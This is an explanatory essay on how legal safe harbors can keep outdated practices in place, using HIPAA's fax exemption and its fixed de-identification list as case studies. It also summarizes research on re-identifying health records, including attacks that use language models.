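# How legal safe harbors lock in outdated safety practices

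## What a legal safe harbor is and how it can hold a practice in place

A safe harbor is a legal provision under which following a stated practice counts as meeting a duty, or limits liability. More than a million American employers a year rely on one when they check new hires against E-Verify, a federal service that confirms a person's right to work. An employer that ran the check faces no penalty if the worker later turns out to be ineligible. Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025), an account of research by the law professor Susan Morse, points out that an employer that inspects a green card instead has broken no law either. A mandate, by contrast, requires one practice and forbids the alternatives. Morse's *The Truth About Safe Harbors* (2025) explains that safe harbors do not address anything outside their terms. The alternatives stay lawful, but they are riskier.

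The extra risk starts to matter when a better practice comes along. Lock-in means a practice stays in use after a better one is available because leaving it is costly or legally risky. The fax machine in American medicine is a familiar example. Lawmakers now face this problem with artificial intelligence, where the practices a law might protect, such as evaluations and red-teaming, are new. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Red-teaming means trying to find a system's weaknesses by deliberately making it fail or cause harm. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) observe in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that AI standards are arriving unusually early, before engineers have agreed on norms or seen many accidents.

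According to Davies (2026), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, Congress almost never calls a provision a "safe harbor"; judges, officials and lawyers attach the name afterwards. The term also has a second use in AI policy, where *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it to mean reduced penalties or immunity for a company that audits itself, promptly discloses the violations it finds and corrects them. This kind of provision does not endorse any particular safety practice, so it is much less likely to lock one in.

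### Degrees of protection

The following legal devices push a firm toward a practice, roughly from strongest to weakest.

1. *Mandate.* The law requires the practice. A firm that uses something else is in breach, even if the substitute is better.
2. *Deemed compliance.* The law treats anyone who follows the practice as having met the duty. Evidence that the practice was inadequate changes nothing.
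3. *Affirmative defense.* The firm must prove that it followed the practice. If it does, the claim against it fails even if the rest of the claim is true.
4. *Rebuttable presumption.* The court starts from the conclusion that the firm met its duty, and the other side may overturn that conclusion with evidence, for instance that the firm knew its method no longer worked.
5. *Evidence of care.* The judge or jury hears that the firm followed the practice and gives the fact whatever weight it seems to deserve.

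Most lawyers would call deemed compliance and the affirmative defense safe harbors, and the rebuttable presumption a weaker, related protection. This ranking by strength is rough because scope matters too. A complete defense against one kind of claim may protect a firm less than a presumption that covers every claim. E-Verify, for example, shields an employer from penalties for hiring an ineligible worker, but a worker whom the database wrongly rejected might still sue for discrimination.

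The protected practice can also be a procedure. Pope (2012), in *Physicians and Safe Harbor Legal Immunity*, distinguishes medical safe harbors that describe the safe conduct itself from those that prescribe steps to follow because nobody can describe the safe conduct in advance. For example, a 1986 federal statute protects doctors who discipline a colleague if they made a reasonable effort to find the facts, gave notice and held a hearing. Such steps allow the underlying practice to improve, though the procedure can also become outdated.

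### The ordinary rule: neither custom nor statute settles the matter

Without a safe harbor, American courts judge most accidents by the ordinary negligence standard of reasonable care, meaning what a careful person or firm would have done in the circumstances. In the classic case on outdated practice, the tugboats *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges north from Virginia in March 1928 when a gale struck off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. Four other tugs on the same route had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The three masters from those tugs who testified had heard weather forecasts by radio. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* carried only their masters' private radio sets, and neither set worked properly.

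No statute required tugs to carry radio receivers. The federal radio law covered steamers carrying fifty or more people, and it concerned transmitters for calling for help. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), still found the tug owner at fault because radio had become almost universal on coastwise tugs; one captain put the share at 90 percent. On appeal, Hand (1932) found no general custom, since only one company supplied sets to its tugs, but he also held the owner liable. He reasoned that a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. He thought courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

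Hand did not need such a broad statement to decide the case. Some tugs had radios and some did not, and he said that the court could then simply hold that the careful operators were right. But law students learn the broad statement, and it matters for lock-in because it means that even a whole industry cannot make an old practice legally safe by agreeing to keep it.

Following a statute gives a defendant only slightly more protection. Compliance is evidence of care, but a jury may still find that a careful person would have taken further precautions. *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014) traces this rule to *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives*, an 1892 case about a railroad crossing, in which the Supreme Court held that legislators cannot fix in advance what care every crossing will need. The rule remains in section 16 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the common law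 published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Breaking a safety statute normally counts as negligence in itself, but section 15, in the text that Lewis & Clark Law School reproduces, excuses a violation where obeying would have been more dangerous than disobeying.

Geistfeld explains the rule by comparing burdens with expected harm. Reasonable care requires a precaution whenever its burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A statute aimed at one risk shows that its precaution is justified for that risk, but leaves open whether a second risk justifies doing more. Courts sometimes accept compliance as a complete defense when nothing about the situation called for more than the legislature required. Geistfeld extends the idea to agencies that weighed all the relevant risks and feasible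 precautions before choosing a rule. That reasoning is strong for a precaution the agency considered and rejected, but has little force for one that engineers invented ten years later.

Modern technology cases follow the same pattern. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported decisions involving technologies from railroads to digital platforms and found that compliance with a standard almost never decides a case. They expect courts to treat AI standards the same way unless a legislature tells them otherwise. Their sample is fairly small and leaves out unreported cases, so it is better evidence of how judges reason than of what firms pay to settle.

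### Why legislatures grant safe harbors

Firms dislike the openness of the negligence standard because they learn what care it required only after an accident, from a jury. Legal scholars distinguish rules, which set the content of the law in advance (a posted speed limit), from standards in the legal sense, which leave it for a judge to decide later (a ban on unreasonable speed). Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) relies on legal economist Louis Kaplow's account of the tradeoff, in which rules take more work to write but less to predict and apply. Cauble's *Safe Harbors in Tax Law* (2014) analyzes safe harbors as hybrids of the two. A firm that stays within the safe harbor has the certainty of a rule, while conduct outside it still falls under the general standard.

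Legal certainty is worth money to insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, notes that one court ruling can change the risk on every policy an insurer has sold. It suggests that legislatures could limit this danger by making certification to a recognized standard an affirmative defense, but warns that this could lock a premature or slow-to-update standard into law.

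Safe harbors also make compliance cheaper, since a small firm can follow a checklist without paying for a legal opinion. They encourage adoption by rewarding laggards who take up practices they might otherwise skip. In the early 1990s, several American states protected doctors who followed clinical guidelines, hoping they would stop ordering tests only for fear of lawsuits. Pope calls the results mixed or uncertain, so the benefits may be smaller in practice than in theory.

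### The arithmetic of staying put

Suppose a firm's old practice exposes it to 10 units of expected liability a year, and a new practice would cut that to 6 but cost 1 unit more to run. By Geistfeld's test the new practice is worth adopting, since it prevents 4 units of harm for 1 unit of cost. Whether the firm adopts it depends on whether the law protects the old practice from liability.

| Legal position | Yearly cost of the old practice | Yearly cost of the new practice | What the firm does |
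|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | 10 | 6 + 1 = 7 | Switches |
| Full protection for the old practice only | 0 | 6 + 1 = 7 | Stays |
| Full protection for both practices | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Stays |
| Compliance is only evidence, which cuts liability on the old practice by a fifth | 8 | 6 + 1 = 7 | Switches |

A safe harbor can hold a practice in place in two ways. When it protects only the old practice, a firm that switches takes on 6 units of liability it could have avoided by doing nothing. It also removes the reward for improving. Under ordinary negligence, the 4 units of liability the firm saves by switching pay for the extra running cost, but under full protection the firm has no liability left to save.

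The two effects need different fixes. Adding the new practice to the protected list removes the penalty for switching, which is enough if the new practice is also cheaper to run. A firm that would save 2 units a year in running costs would switch as soon as the law protected both practices. If the new practice costs more to run, as in the table, the firm will switch only if the legislature takes the old practice off the list. The firm then compares 10 with 1.

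Partial protection can be enough to cause lock-in. In the example, the firm keeps the old practice once the law removes more than three tenths of its liability for that practice, because the liability then falls from 10 to below 7. A presumption that halved the liability would therefore be enough. The text of a statute doesn't show what fraction of liability it removes, so the ranking of legal devices gives a rough forecast at best.

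Real firms may value protection even more than these sums imply. An expected liability of 6 may represent a 6 percent chance of losing 100, and a cautious manager will pay more than 6 to avoid that risk. Morse became interested in safe harbors as a tax lawyer, when she saw clients work hard to qualify for them although nothing required it. She says that if officials tell lobbyists they may spend up to $10 on a meal without being questioned, lobbyists will tend to spend $10.

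In her most telling case, the Texas education agency told school districts in 2004 that a special-education share of no more than 8.5 percent of pupils would not raise an audit flag. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7 to 8.6 percent, and the agency dropped the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand. The figures lack a comparison to other states, but a decline that ends almost exactly at the threshold is hard to attribute to chance. Morse blames the people who apply a safe harbor on others' behalf, such as administrators and employers, because they save money by treating the boundary as a hard limit and do not bear the harm to those outside it.

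A safe harbor becomes outdated faster when it protects a specific practice. A prescriptive rule names the technology or procedure to use, while an outcome-based rule states the result to achieve and leaves the method open. A law that adopts an outside standard can make a fixed reference to one dated edition or a moving reference to whichever edition is current. A prescriptive safe harbor with a fixed reference is the clearest kind, but it also becomes outdated the fastest. Dickinson argues that the effort of making a rule becomes a handicap when technology changes quickly, since lawmakers must repeat it for every revision, and concludes that general negligence law usually copes better than new statutes.

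That conclusion goes too far if it implies that courts are quick. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) agree that case-by-case judgment adapts more easily than regulation, and they urge legislatures to be cautious about letting compliance shield AI developers from lawsuits. They also note that a final judgment can take years or even decades, that most viable claims settle, and that victims often struggle to prove what caused their loss. Such weak enforcement can preserve an old practice even without a safe harbor. If the firm in the example expected to pay only a fifth of the liability in the table, it would compare 2 with 2.2 and keep the old practice.

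### Separating the law's effect from other causes

An old practice that survives under a safe harbor may owe its survival to something else. Three questions help to tell.

1. Was a better practice available, and when?
2. Did the law protect the old practice more than the new one?
3. Did the old practice last longer where the protection applied?

As with the tugs, "available" should mean that a firm could buy the thing at a tolerable price and rely on it. The date matters because a law cannot have delayed a practice that did not yet exist. Answering the question about unequal protection requires reading the provision itself, because people often credit a law with a protection that its text does not contain. If the law protects old and new practices equally, it does not penalize firms for leaving the old one, and only the lack of a reward for improvement can be holding them back.

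The comparison over time and place is the most valuable evidence and the hardest to get. It might be between two states, or between firms a law covers and similar firms it doesn't. A legislature may also have protected a practice because everyone already used it.

Three rival explanations for why outdated practices persist are common. Switching costs, such as new equipment, retraining and rewritten contracts, can keep a firm on an inferior system under any liability rule. Some practices are useful only if other firms use them too, so no firm gains by switching first. Payment rules can also keep an old method in use when an insurer or a government program pays for it but not for the new one. These causes can reinforce a safe harbor. If protection leads every firm in an industry to buy the same system, the need to match the others may keep that system in place after the legislature repeals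 the protection.

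## Fax machines in American medicine

American doctors and hospitals still fax patient records to one another, and people often blame the health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). One sentence in its regulations does exempt paper faxes from some security duties. That gives fax a small advantage over electronic methods, but hospitals would probably still be faxing without the exemption.

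### What HIPAA covers

HIPAA binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes and enforces its rules. The Privacy Rule limits how these organizations use and disclose information that identifies a patient, whether on a screen, on paper or spoken. The Security Rule applies only to electronic information. It requires an organization to analyze its risks and then adopt administrative safeguards such as staff training, physical safeguards such as locked rooms, and technical safeguards such as access controls.

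When HHS issued the Security Rule in the Federal Register (2003), it declined to name particular technologies because technology was "simply moving too fast". Some of the rule's specifications are compulsory. Others are "addressable", meaning an organization must adopt them if they are reasonable for it, or else record why they are not and look for an equivalent. This is close to an outcome-based rule, which should stay useful as technology changes, but the definition that sets the rule's scope became outdated.

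### The sentence about fax

The Security Rule covers a transmission only if it travels by "electronic media", a term defined in federal regulations at 45 CFR § 160.103. In July 2026 the government's online copy, eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions*, still excluded paper sent by fax and voice sent by telephone from that definition if the information "did not exist in electronic form immediately before the transmission".

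HHS never found that fax was secure. Paper-to-paper faxes fell outside the rule because HHS had proposed standards for electronic information only. Some commenters asked it to cover paper as well. HHS agreed that paper records deserved protection but declined to widen the rule, leaving open the possibility of a separate one later. The draft rule also exempted "faxback" systems, in which a caller requests information by phone and a computer faxes it back. The final rule covered them because leaving them out would have created a "huge loophole".

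Many paper documents start as computer files, so it was unclear whether a printout counted as paper. HHS's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013) added the word "immediately" at a commenter's suggestion. A printed page fed into a fax machine is now exempt even if it came from an electronic file.

| What someone sends or keeps | Does the Security Rule apply? |
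|---|---|
| A handwritten note fed through a fax machine | No |
| A page printed from an electronic record, then fed through a fax machine | No |
| A document faxed directly from a computer | Yes |
| A record that a computer faxes out after a telephone request | Yes for the fax, no for the request |
| A copy that stays in the fax machine's memory | Yes |

The Military Health System makes the same distinction. Its *Electronic Media* (2015) includes data sent with a computer fax program in its definition but leaves out traditional paper-to-paper fax. Oddly, the Security Rule therefore applies when a nurse faxes a page of a patient's record straight from a computer, but not when the nurse prints the same page and feeds it through a fax machine.

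### An exemption, not immunity

Faxing a paper record avoids the Security Rule, but the Privacy Rule still applies, according to HHS's *Does the Security Rule apply to written and oral communications?* This differs from following a safe harbor, which meets a duty rather than avoiding one.

The Privacy Rule also requires safeguards, and it covers information in every form. FindLaw's *Analysis & Comments On Health and Human Services' Just-Released HIPAA Security Rules* (2003) called this requirement a "mini-security rule" and noted that it took effect in April 2003, well before the Security Rule did in 2005. For faxes, HHS suggests confirming an unfamiliar number with the recipient and programming frequently used numbers into the machine. An office that skipped such steps and faxed a patient's test results to a stranger could face a penalty, and the fax exemption would give it no defense. The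 exemption is not a safe harbor like others in HIPAA, such as the list of 18 identifiers whose removal makes a record legally anonymous and the relief from breach notices for encrypted data.

The Privacy Rule also does not favor fax over newer methods. HHS allows doctors to share records for treatment by phone, fax or e-mail if they use reasonable safeguards. HHS's *Does the HIPAA Privacy Rule permit health care providers to use e-mail* allows e-mail to patients on the same condition.

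The exemption still makes paper faxing cheaper, because providers do not have to meet the Security Rule's requirements for it, but they remain liable for careless disclosures. A hospital with electronic records saves little, because it needs a full security program for those records anyway. A small office that keeps its charts on paper saves more. A provider that never sends health information electronically for a covered transaction, such as an insurance claim, is not subject to HIPAA at all.

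A mistaken belief could also work like a safe harbor. If an office manager thinks HIPAA permits faxing but forbids e-mail, the office will keep faxing even if the regulations allow e-mail. HHS has published answers on whether doctors may use e-mail, which suggests the confusion is common, though it is hard to know how many offices act on it.

### How many hospitals still fax

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, uses the American Hospital Association's annual survey to track how hospitals share records. In 2017, 66 percent of hospitals routinely sent summaries of care outside their own system by mail or fax, and 73 percent received them that way (ONC, 2018).

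The most recent comparable figures, for 2023, appear in TechTarget's *ONC: Health information exchange happening more via Direct*. The share of hospitals using fax fell from 71 percent in 2018 to 67 percent in 2023, and the share using it often fell from 40 to 30 percent. TechTarget refers only to fax, but ONC tracks mail and fax together, so the numbers for fax alone may be lower. The figures also leave out doctors' practices.

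Electronic exchange grew much faster over the same period. Direct, a secure messaging standard that resembles e-mail, dates from 2010. Between 2018 and 2023, the share of hospitals sending records through Direct rose from 49 to 66 percent, and the share sending them through national networks rose from 34 to 67 percent. According to ONC's *Achieving Widespread Use of Direct Secure Messaging by US Hospitals*, 58 percent of hospitals often used Direct to send records in 2023, about twice the share that often used mail or fax. In 2025, 76 percent of hospitals sent, received, found and integrated records electronically, according to ONC's *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals*.

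A better method had been available for more than a decade, and most hospitals had adopted it while keeping their fax machines. This casts doubt on the idea that legal risk keeps hospitals away from electronic methods, since a hospital that feared them would not have adopted them.

### Why hospitals keep the machine

A hospital can stop faxing only when everyone it sends records to can receive them another way, and many cannot. In ONC's *Interoperable Exchange of Patient Health Information Among U.S. Hospitals 2023* (2024), only 16 percent of hospitals reported sending summaries of care to most or all of the nursing homes and other long-term care providers they deal with, and 17 percent reported doing so for mental health and addiction services. HHS's examples of lawful faxes include a hospital sending care instructions to a nursing home.

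Hospitals can have trouble sending data electronically even to well-equipped recipients. Wicklund, writing for the trade publication HealthLeaders about ONC's data for 2017 to 2021, describes hospitals whose partners had no system to receive data, used a different vendor's platform or had electronic addresses that were hard to find. Any fax machine can reach any other manufacturer's machine through an ordinary phone number.

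Small hospitals also use mail and fax more than larger ones. *The types of hospitals still most likely to share medical records*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a Government Accountability Office finding that 47.4 percent of small hospitals sent records by mail or fax, compared with 30.3 percent of medium and large ones. Mail or fax was the most common method at small hospitals and the fourth most common at larger ones. The same exemption covers both groups, so it cannot explain the gap by itself. Differences in money, staff and the quality of record systems are more likely reasons.

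Insurers are another source of faxes. Before paying a claim, an insurer often wants supporting records such as test results or a doctor's notes. Until 2026, HIPAA's regulations had no standard format for sending these "claims attachments" electronically. The slides for a town hall on the new rule, *Improving Health Care Efficiency* (2026), list the missing standard among the reasons that mail and fax persisted.

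HHS finally adopted national standards for electronic claims attachments in *Administrative Simplification; Adoption of Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments Transactions* (2026), published on March 24, 2026. The rule carries out requirements that Congress wrote into HIPAA in 1996 and the Affordable Care Act in 2010. It took effect on May 26, 2026, and organizations have until May 26, 2028 to comply, according to *CMS Administrative Simplification* (2026), a fact sheet from AHIMA, a health records association. HME News' *New CMS final rule adopts national standards for electronic claims attachments* (2026) quotes Mehmet Oz, head of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, as saying, "The 1980s called, and they want their fax machines back." The rule covers records going to insurers, so it will do little about faxes between doctors.

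The three-decade delay probably did more to keep fax in use than the exemption did. Without a common format, a hospital dealing with a dozen insurers could not build one electronic process that worked for all of them, but it could send faxes to all of them.

Some other regulations mention fax by name. Federal drug rules, for example, allow doctors to fax certain prescriptions for controlled drugs to a pharmacy. These rules keep fax lawful and familiar but rarely make it the only option. Pharmacies can now receive the same prescriptions electronically.

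In August 2018 Seema Verma, then the head of CMS, called on software developers to help make doctors' offices fax-free by 2020. The call had no legal force and little effect. Five years later about two thirds of hospitals were still using mail or fax.

### England's ban

England is a useful comparison because it has no HIPAA and its government can give orders to a national health service. In July 2018 the Royal College of Surgeons reported, from a freedom of information request, that hospital trusts in the National Health Service (NHS) had more than 8,000 fax machines. That December the health secretary, Matt Hancock, banned trusts from buying new machines from January 2019 and told them to stop using fax by March 31, 2020. The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, *Health and Social Care Secretary bans fax machines in NHS* (2018), said that trusts would be monitored quarterly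 until they declared themselves "fax free". Family doctors had a similar commitment in their national contract. NHS England's *Removing faxes practice guide* (2020) stated that practices would stop using fax by April 2020, although such requirements depended on the available technology.

Progress was uneven. Digital Health's *Trusts set to miss Axe the Fax deadline* (2019) reported that Newcastle's trust, which had the most machines in the country, had cut them from 603 to 208. Leeds had pledged to remove 95 percent of its 350 machines by the start of 2019 but had removed only 54 percent by the time of the report. It was also testing an online service that would replace the machines but still send and receive faxes. Later that year, *NHS trusts risk failing to reach axe the fax target* (Postelnicu, 2019), also citing information requests, reported that trusts risked missing the deadline.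 These counts predate March 2020, so they do not show whether the NHS eventually removed its remaining machines.

The English case weakens the argument against HIPAA. England's health service, which HIPAA doesn't cover, had still accumulated thousands of fax machines, and many of its hospitals struggled to give them up even when ordered to. The order seems to have sped up their removal, since Newcastle got rid of about two thirds of its machines in roughly a year. A mandate can solve a problem that individual hospitals cannot, because it makes everyone change at about the same time.

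### How much the law explains

The exemption applies throughout the United States, so nobody can compare similar American hospitals with and without it. Indirect evidence suggests it accounts for only a small part of American faxing. Frequent faxing fell by a quarter between 2018 and 2023 while the exemption's wording stayed the same, and small hospitals with fewer electronic connections fax the most. The exemption probably matters most in small practices that still work on paper, but the hospital surveys cannot confirm or rule that out.

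The definition has been harder to change than the technology. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (January 2025) proposed deleting the fax sentence. The department reasoned that almost all data now travels electronically because internet phone services and mobile networks are rapidly replacing traditional landlines. The definition would then exclude only handwritten paper that someone mails or delivers by hand. HHS also wrote that organizations must already protect electronic health information sent through fax equipment, which leaves some doubt about how far the exemption still protects an office whose fax machine uses an internet phone line.

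The deletion is part of a much larger, stalled revision of the Security Rule. The federal regulatory agenda reclassified the revision as a "long-term action" and moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027, according to the law firm McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, cautions that such dates are only projections. If HHS meets this date, the distinction it drew in 2003 will have lasted 24 years.

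If the sentence were deleted, hospitals could still send paper faxes, but the faxes would have to meet the same security duties as other electronic transmissions. The change would also provide the comparison that is now missing. If faxing dropped sharply in the following years, and faster than it was already falling, the exemption would turn out to have mattered more than the present evidence suggests.

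## The fixed list for anonymizing health records

HIPAA's rule on anonymizing health records is a safe harbor in name and in fact, while the fax exemption only resembles one. A hospital that deletes 18 kinds of identifier from its records may share or sell the rest without asking its patients. HHS published the list in 2000, mainly to stop people from matching hospital data to voter rolls. The list is still in force, although software can now guess some of the deleted facts from what remains.

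### Two ways out of the Privacy Rule

Under 45 CFR § 164.514, health information falls outside the Privacy Rule if it does not identify a person and there is no reasonable basis to believe it could. Paragraph (b) gives two ways to meet that test.

The safe harbor method requires an organization to remove identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

- names, full-face photographs, and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints
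- places smaller than a state, and all parts of dates except the year
- telephone numbers, fax numbers, e-mail addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and license numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. Ages over 89 become "90 or older". The organization must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient.

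The other method, expert determination, replaces the list with the judgment of a person with suitable statistical experience, who must find that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the reasons. HHS requires no particular degree and sets no numerical limit. The expert considers who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably obtain, so the finding can change as technology does. If the risk is too high, the expert might delete some values, replace exact ages with ranges or alter figures slightly. One common target is k-anonymity, which means that each record matches at least *k* people on the details an outsider could look up.

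Data that pass either test leave the Privacy Rule altogether. The recipient does not even have to promise not to identify anyone.

### What the list removes and what it leaves

This invented record shows the safe harbor method at work.

| Field | Original record | After applying the list |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Ruth Alder | Removed |
| Birth date | March 14, 1951 | 1951 |
| Sex | Female | Female |
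| ZIP code | 02138 | 021 |
| Admission | June 3, 2024 | 2024 |
| Record number | 4471902 | Removed |
| Doctor | Samuel Ortiz | May stay |
| Diagnosis | Broken hip, Parkinson's disease | Unchanged |
| Nurse's note | Retired cellist, fell while feeding her alpacas | Probably unchanged |

If a note describes a patient as a cellist with alpacas, a neighbor would recognize the patient at once. Whether the hospital must delete the note depends on the list's final catch-all item and on the actual-knowledge condition. Under HHS's guidance, a hospital must remove "former president of the State University" but may keep a stray "Newark, NJ" if nobody can tell what it refers to. The note about the cellist falls somewhere between these two examples.

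HHS interprets "actual knowledge" as clear and direct knowledge that someone could identify a patient from the data. A hospital does not have actual knowledge just because it has read studies on re-identification, the matching of anonymized records to named people. HHS says a broader reading would defeat the purpose of giving organizations a simple method.

The narrow reading protects the list from new evidence, and it may also discourage hospitals from looking for any. If a hospital tests its own scrubbed records and manages to name a patient, it has probably acquired the knowledge that ends its legal protection, which it would have kept by not testing.

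### The evidence behind the list

In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist then at MIT, bought the voter roll for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. She compared it with hospital records that had been stripped of names but still listed each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. She found the governor's records and mailed them to him, according to *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* (Krzyzanowski and Manson, 2022). HHS responded in its 1999 draft rule by banning every geographic detail below the state. Public comments persuaded the department to allow three-digit ZIP codes in the final rule.

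Sweeney estimated that a five-digit ZIP code, full birth date and sex together single out 87 percent of Americans. Slides by the epidemiologist Barth-Jones (2020) cite lower, later estimates of 63 percent, by Philippe Golle in 2006, and 28 percent. The difference matters little for judging the list, because even 28 percent would be far too high and the list no longer allows that combination. Sweeney (2018) reports that the share of unique people falls from 87 percent with a full birth date to 3.7 percent with month and year, and to 0.04 percent with the year alone. HHS cites the same 0.04 percent for birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code. That is roughly 130,000 Americans.

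To identify someone whose record is unique, an attacker still needs a source that links a name to the same details. Benitez and Malin (2010), in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule*, modeled both uniqueness and linkage to names, using the 2000 census and each state's rules on releasing voter rolls. If an attacker knew everyone's birth year, sex and race, between 0.01 and 0.25 percent of a state's residents would be unique in data that complied with the list. The figure was 10 to 60 percent for a "limited data set", a HIPAA category that keeps full dates and counties but requires the recipient to sign an agreement.

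The attack was even harder with voter rolls, because many states withhold some of the details. In North Carolina, where the roll was free, an attacker could expect 1,431 correct matches. In West Virginia, the attacker could expect one, at a cost of $17,000. These results support the list as a protection, but only against an attacker who uses demographic facts alone.

### Attacks that use other details

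*Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* (Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues, 2017) tested a different kind of attack on a study of pollution in 50 California homes. One team held the participants' names while another tried to work them out from data that complied with the list. The attackers had a property tax register, bought from the county for $35, that gave the owner, number of rooms and year of construction for each home in a neighborhood called Atchison Village. The pollution study recorded the same housing details, which the list does not mention. The attackers correctly named 8 of the 32 participants there. With ranges of 10 or 20 years in place of exact birth years, they named only one.

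The sample was tiny, and the register suited the data unusually well. HIPAA also did not cover the study, because the researchers were not providing medical care. The experiment still shows that the risk depends on which other fields a dataset contains, and no fixed list can cover them all.

Hospital data have a similar weakness. In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues matched newspaper stories about accidents and illnesses to statewide hospital records from Maine and Vermont. After they edited the records to meet the list's standard, the match rate was 3.2 percent in Maine and 10.6 percent in Vermont. Those rates apply to people whose hospital stays made the news, so an ordinary patient's risk is much lower.

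### Language models and clinical notes

The list also applies to free text such as doctors' notes, which is harder to anonymize than tables because identifying details can appear anywhere in it. Hospitals usually rely on software to find the identifiers, with widely varying results. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that caught 39 percent of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools caught 97 percent. The answer keys that researchers use to grade such software can also be incomplete. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that a language model found identifiers that both the software and the keys had missed.

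Those are failures to apply the list, but the more serious question is what a reader can infer when the software works as intended. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, trained a model to match masked notes from heart failure patients in New York to a database of several thousand patient profiles. The model matched 9 percent of the notes to the right patient even after the best masking tool had hidden more than a fifth of the text. The attacker already held every patient's profile, and the researchers had chosen notes rich in identifying details, so 9 percent is closer to a worst case than to an average.

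Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, ran a larger test on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They removed the listed identifiers with Philter, a widely used program, then trained a small language model to guess six facts from the scrubbed text: the patient's sex, borough, neighborhood income and type of insurance, and the year and month of the note. For each patient in a test group of about 17,000, they searched a patient database for people who fit the guesses and picked one at random.

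At best, this found the right person 0.34 percent of the time, or about 58 patients in a group of 17,000, compared with 0.0091 percent for an attacker who always guessed the most common values. The test assumed that the attacker had a complete patient database and many notes to train on, which few outsiders would have. But the model was small by current standards, and a real attacker could search social media instead of choosing at random.

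The same study measured how well a model could tell which borough a patient lived in, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The model scored 83 with the full note, 78 with the scrubbed note and 59 with the diagnosis alone. Deleting the listed identifiers therefore removed little of the information about where patients lived. Jiang and colleagues conclude that no longer list would solve the problem, because the medical content that makes a note useful also gives clues to the patient's identity.

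The issue extends beyond medicine. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found that a language model could infer sensitive demographic traits from a person's writing style even after researchers had removed names and explicit disclosures. Learning someone's likely traits is less harmful than learning their name, but it is the first step of the attack on the NYU notes.

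### Why the list has not changed

HHS has returned to the subject without rewriting the list. It held a workshop in 2010 and then issued guidance that clarified the rule but did not change it, according to Mondaq's *OCR Issues Guidance on Methods for De-identification of PHI*. One item on the list can stay current without a rewrite, because the rule tells organizations to use current census data when deciding which ZIP codes to hide. Yet HHS's page, last reviewed in February 2025, still listed 17 restricted areas based on the 2000 census, with a warning not to rely on them if newer data existed.

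Defenders of the list argue that it still does what HHS intended. Deven McGraw, then a senior HHS privacy official, said in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* that critics who object to any remaining risk misunderstand the purpose of de-identification. HHS has always said that some risk remains under both methods. Measured risk can also be very low. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification* (2026) cites an audit estimating that fewer than 0.025 percent of patients were at risk, and only through dates that had been shifted rather than deleted. Health Data Management also reported Sweeney's complaint that the regulation never defines how much risk is acceptable.

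A simple list also helps research, because small teams can apply it without hiring a statistician. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) notes that a method set by law reduces legal liability and the risk to a hospital's reputation. Stricter rules would have drawbacks. Researchers already complain that three-digit ZIP codes are too coarse for mapping disease, so many of the people who want the list revised want it loosened.

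Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals selling into the multibillion-dollar market for anonymized health data have little reason to adopt methods that cost more or make the data less useful. This is a plausible reason the list has not been revised, but they do not show that sellers have blocked a revision.

### Whether the expert route prevents lock-in

Measuring the risk of each dataset before releasing it is a better practice than following the list. The rule has always allowed this through the expert route, which gives the same legal protection. On paper, then, the law does not penalize a hospital that stops using the list.

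Most organizations seem to stay with the list. Krzyzanowski and Manson call it the de facto standard and say organizations do not often use expert determination, because its requirements are vague and it puts heavy pressure on the expert. Exact shares are hard to find, since an organization has to show HHS its expert's analysis only on request. The pattern fits the earlier example, in which a firm that has full protection for two practices picks the cheaper one. The list costs less and offers more certainty, and a hospital gains no extra legal protection by doing better.

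The expert route mainly attracts organizations that want to release more detail than the list allows, such as full dates or smaller areas. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes a tailored analysis for the Heritage Health Prize, a contest to predict hospital stays from insurance claims, that kept the risk of re-identification at or below the level the list permits. Because "very small" risk had no official definition, the list had become the standard for judging the expert route.

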